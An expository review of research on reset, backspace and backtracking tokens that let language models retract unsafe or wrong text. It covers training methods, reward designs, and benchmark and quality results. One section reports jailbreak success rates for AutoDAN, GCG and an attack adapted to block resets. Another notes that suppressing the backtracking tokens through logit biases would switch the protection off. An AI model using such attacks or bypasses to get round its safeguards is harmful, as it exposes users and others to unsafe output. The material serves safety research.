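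Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so the researchers occasionally inserted a random wrong token into the training text, followed by a backspace. They also had the model generate text during training and penalised sequences that didn't resemble the data. When the trained model produces a backspace, the software rolls back the key-value cache by one token, which also removes the mistake from the model's context.

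The backspace token did little without the new training objective. Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on web text and measured the results with MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human writing. The model scored 0.85 with ordinary training, 0.84 with ordinary training plus backspaces, and 0.91 with the full method. On arithmetic problems, the model learned more from realistic mistakes, such as a wrong digit, than from random tokens. In four printed examples, the researchers inserted wrong digits and the model deleted them in all four, but only two of its final answers were correct (three, according to the caption).

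### A reset token

Deleting one token at a time is slow when a whole reply has gone wrong. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a reset token that discards everything written so far, and then start a new reply. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging violence. The model writes "Sure," then resets and asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

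The training data came from public sets of paired replies, with 12,260 pairs for general helpfulness and 1,367 for safety. Each safety pair had a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. Training had two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the software cut the unsafe reply at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the fragment unsafe. The model then learned to follow that fragment with a reset token and the safe reply. It wasn't trained to write the fragment itself.
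2. In preference tuning, the model learned to prefer one text over another. An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply ranked above the full unsafe reply. A safe reply ranked above a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe reply.

Both texts in a preference pair begin with the same words, so the probability of those words cancels out of the comparison. Training therefore acts on the decision to reset or continue, and on the text that follows.

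The table shows the share of unsafe replies to 1,033 harmful prompts, with greedy decoding.

| Model | Training | Unsafe without reset token | Unsafe with reset token | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuning only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

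Fine-tuning alone had little effect because the models almost never used the token. After both stages, Llama reset on half of the prompts, although the version without the token gave unsafe replies to only about one in twenty. Many resets were therefore probably unnecessary. In one example, the model refused a request, reset and refused again in different words. Llama Guard 2 also labelled the final replies, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with that classifier.

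The reset token also improved safety more than a simple retry did. At a temperature of 1, the share of unsafe replies from Llama rose to 14.4% without the token and 2.8% with it. When the researchers had the version without the token write two replies and kept the safer one, it was still less safe than the version with the token writing only one.

### The rejected draft stays in the context

Ordinary rollback deletes the bad text from the prefix, but a reset leaves it there and in the key-value cache. The software removes the bad draft only from what the user sees, so the model writes its second reply with the first reply and the reset token still in its context.

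Keeping the rejected draft in context avoids the main problem with plain retries, which start from the same prefix with the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the draft can help the model write a safer reply, but they don't compare keeping it with deleting it. The software also doesn't have to restore the cache or the recurrent state, though a parser that enforces a format would still have to return to an earlier state because it must follow the visible text.

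The rejected draft takes up space in the context, and the user has to wait while the model writes it. On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on average and reduced the output per second by about 12%. Resets also make streaming harder, because they can come at any point in a reply, so the hold-back buffer would have to hold the whole reply.

### Going back part of the way

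Starting again is wasteful if a long answer contains one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, give the example of several pages of correct code with a single offensive comment. Their method, also called BSAFE, replaces only the faulty passage:

1. The model produces a backtrack token.
2. It copies out the faulty passage word for word, which identifies the text to remove.
3. It produces a replace token and writes a safe version.
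4. It continues the answer from there.

Each safety policy can have its own backtrack token, for example one for racism and another for sexism. A developer can then set a separate logit bias for each policy. A medical researcher could turn off the token for medical advice and leave the others unchanged.

Gemma 2 27B wrote the 128,000 questions and answers used for training, in which harmless answers turned harmful and a safe replacement followed. In a test, the researchers planted the beginning of a toxic passage in 100 otherwise harmless answers and let each version of Gemma 2 9B continue. The model continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% with an earlier reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The test gives BSAFE an advantage because its training examples had the same form.

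BSAFE barely changed scores on the GSM8K and MATH mathematics tests. However, its training data included the training problems from both tests, so these scores are weak evidence of the quality of other answers.

### Learning from its own mistakes

Largely the same group later found, in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), that quality had in fact suffered. A judge model compared how a model trained on BSAFE's data and an ordinary instruction-trained model answered real chat prompts. It preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers only 28.2% of the time. The researchers blame generic, low-quality answers in the data, and add that answers written by one model can be unnatural for another to learn from.

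Each example in their new data set, BSAFE+, starts with a good answer from the model they want to train. Another prompt then has a model insert a harmful passage where it fits the context. The correct number of tokens to delete is therefore known, and the rest of the original answer shows how to continue. The judge preferred the model trained on this data 49.4% of the time, so the loss of quality had almost disappeared.

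The paper's formula for a training example leaves the harmful passage out of the input. Taken literally, it would teach the model to delete safe text, so the actual examples presumably include the passage.

The new method also drops the word-for-word copy. The model produces one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continues. The software holds back a small buffer of text and deletes that many tokens from it. As with the reset token, the deleted text stays in the model's context. On corrected replies, the new method used an average of 73 fewer tokens than BSAFE.

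After fine-tuning on these examples, the model practises on its own output. A critic model reads each complete reply and assigns a reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and didn't backtrack | −1 |
| Backtracked over text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Removed a violation and continued well | +1 |
| Removed a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

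These values determine how certain the model should be before it backtracks. Let q be the probability that the text contains a violation. Leaving the text alone earns 1 − 2q on average. If corrections always succeed, backtracking earns q − 0.5(1 − q), which is higher when q is above 0.43. If only half of the corrections succeed, the threshold rises to 0.52.

The model earns the same reward for correcting a violation as for writing a safe reply from the start. If it reliably corrects unsafe drafts, it has little incentive to make its first draft safe.

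The next table gives the share of harmful results for five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text planted mid-reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| BSAFE+ data only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| BSAFE+ data and reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

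Training on the BSAFE+ data alone was enough for planted text, which resembles the examples in that data. For ordinary harmful requests, the model also needed practice on its own output, because the errors there are its own.

Most of this safety comes from the model's ability to delete what it has written. When Sel and colleagues prevented a fully trained model from producing the backtracking tokens, the share of its results that were harmful rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning without backtracking. A provider that lets users set logit biases must therefore exclude these tokens from that setting, or users could turn the protection off.

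On four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the final models scored within half a point of the originals. These tests would probably not reveal a loss of quality like BSAFE's. The 49.4% preference rate was measured after training on the new data but before reinforcement learning.

The method needs a second model, the critic, only during training. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-written examples. With a weaker, 82% accurate critic, the share of harmful results on ordinary requests was still only 2% to 4%.

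### Recovering without deleting anything

When only the final answer has to be safe, a reasoning model can also recover by changing course partway through its reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that fixed training examples can't prepare a model for this, because the model's own mistakes differ from those in the examples and change during training.

During training, the streaming version of Qwen's classifier checks the model's reasoning and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The software stores the reasoning up to that point, and the model later continues from it. The model gets a reward if its final answer is safe and, when the request is harmless, not a refusal. The classifier isn't needed after training.

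Qwen3-8B originally gave safe answers to 56.0% of the adversarial prompts in one test. A method that uses fixed unsafe openings raised this to 80.2%, and Self-ReSET raised it to 95.1%. The share of harmless requests the model answered fell slightly, from 98.8% to 96.4%, and its mathematics scores didn't fall.

Models recovered much less often when the unsafe reasoning was hard to recognise. In a test where harmful intent entered the reasoning gradually, two other models trained with Self-ReSET recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases. No other method in that comparison exceeded 10.5%.

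### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models against four kinds of attack, including one designed to prevent resets. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Success without reset token | Success with reset token | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening words | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
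| GCG adapted to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

The reset token helped against every attack, but the researchers conclude that the protection is still far from adequate. The AutoDAN row also shows that a reset doesn't always prevent an unsafe reply. The model reset in 84.5% of replies, and 37.0% of attacks succeeded. Since these figures add up to 121.5%, the model must have reset and still given an unsafe reply in at least 21.5% of cases.

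Sel and colleagues' later method reduced GCG's success rate from 65.6% to 4.7% on one set of prompts, and an adapted version of GCG did no better. The models in the two papers were trained differently, so these figures don't show which kind of token protects better.

### Errors the model doesn't recognise

A model trained to rewind itself can miss its own errors. If it fails to detect that a statement is wrong while writing it, it may still fail to detect the error one token later.

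Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, measured this directly in small models trained to write with a cursor and a delete command. Their training text contained wrong tokens copied from nearby words, each followed by a deletion. Diab then inserted a single token, as if the model had just written it, and recorded the probability that the model would delete it next.

| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
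|---|---|
| A repeat of the previous token | .85–.87 |
| A token from nearby text, as in training | .51–.53 |
| A random token | .14–.19 |
| A plausible substitute | .05 |
| The correct token | .04 |

The models deleted the kinds of mistake they had trained on but rarely deleted plausible ones. Training on random words taught them to delete random words, while training on plausible substitutes did little to help them delete random or repeated tokens. The models had at most 300 million parameters, so larger ones may do better.

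Larger models without such training also fail to notice their mistakes in mathematics. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) asked four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to state, after every step of a solution, their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first mistake in 2,017 faulty solutions. At that step, the models' average confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of .50 to .56, where .50 is chance.

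This result suggests that a model needs more than a way to signal doubt. Zhang and colleagues also expect false claims and reasoning errors to be harder to recognise than unsafe text, which is often obvious once written. But the result doesn't prove that a trained reset token would fail on mathematics. Theron's models had no training in monitoring themselves, and might have represented doubt internally without expressing it as a percentage.

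### The cost of a needless reset

A false alarm wastes more work when it removes more text. An unnecessary backspace wastes one token and the step that deletes it, but an unnecessary reset throws away the whole draft. Because the model can reset after any token, keeping the chance of a false reset to 1% over a 500-token reply requires a probability of about 0.00002 per token, if the chances are independent.

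Zhang and colleagues report that their models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety. Their results also show no consistent loss of quality. On MT-Bench, which scores general answers out of 10, Llama scored 6.68 without the reset token and 7.12 with it, while Gemma scored 5.20 without it and 4.96 with it.

A developer can reduce false resets with a negative logit bias on the reset token. A bias of −5 removed most of the delay on harmful prompts and left safety about the same, while a bias of −20 doubled the share of unsafe replies. With greedy decoding and a bias of −5, the model resets only if the reset token was more than about 148 times as likely as any other token before the bias, so the reset token was probably far more likely than any alternative in many of the useful resets.

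In mathematics, false alarms did more damage. Theron replaced the models' stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and told them to re-examine their work if confidence fell below 50%. The table shows how often the models then reached the right answer.

| Model | After a wrong step, 95% → 10% | After sound steps, 95% → 10% | Share of alarms that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 28% |
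| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 21% |

The last column is the break-even point, the share of alarms that must be correct before doubt does more good than harm. It equals the loss on sound steps divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on wrong steps. For Llama, that is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. Phi-4's figure is uncertain because its loss on sound steps could be due to chance.

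No text was deleted in this experiment, so the break-even points for a reset token could differ. An outside detector could instead flag possible problems, and a developer can replace a detector without retraining the generating model. If the model is trained to flag problems itself with special tokens, logit biases can adjust how often it emits each one, but adding a new category of violation requires retraining.
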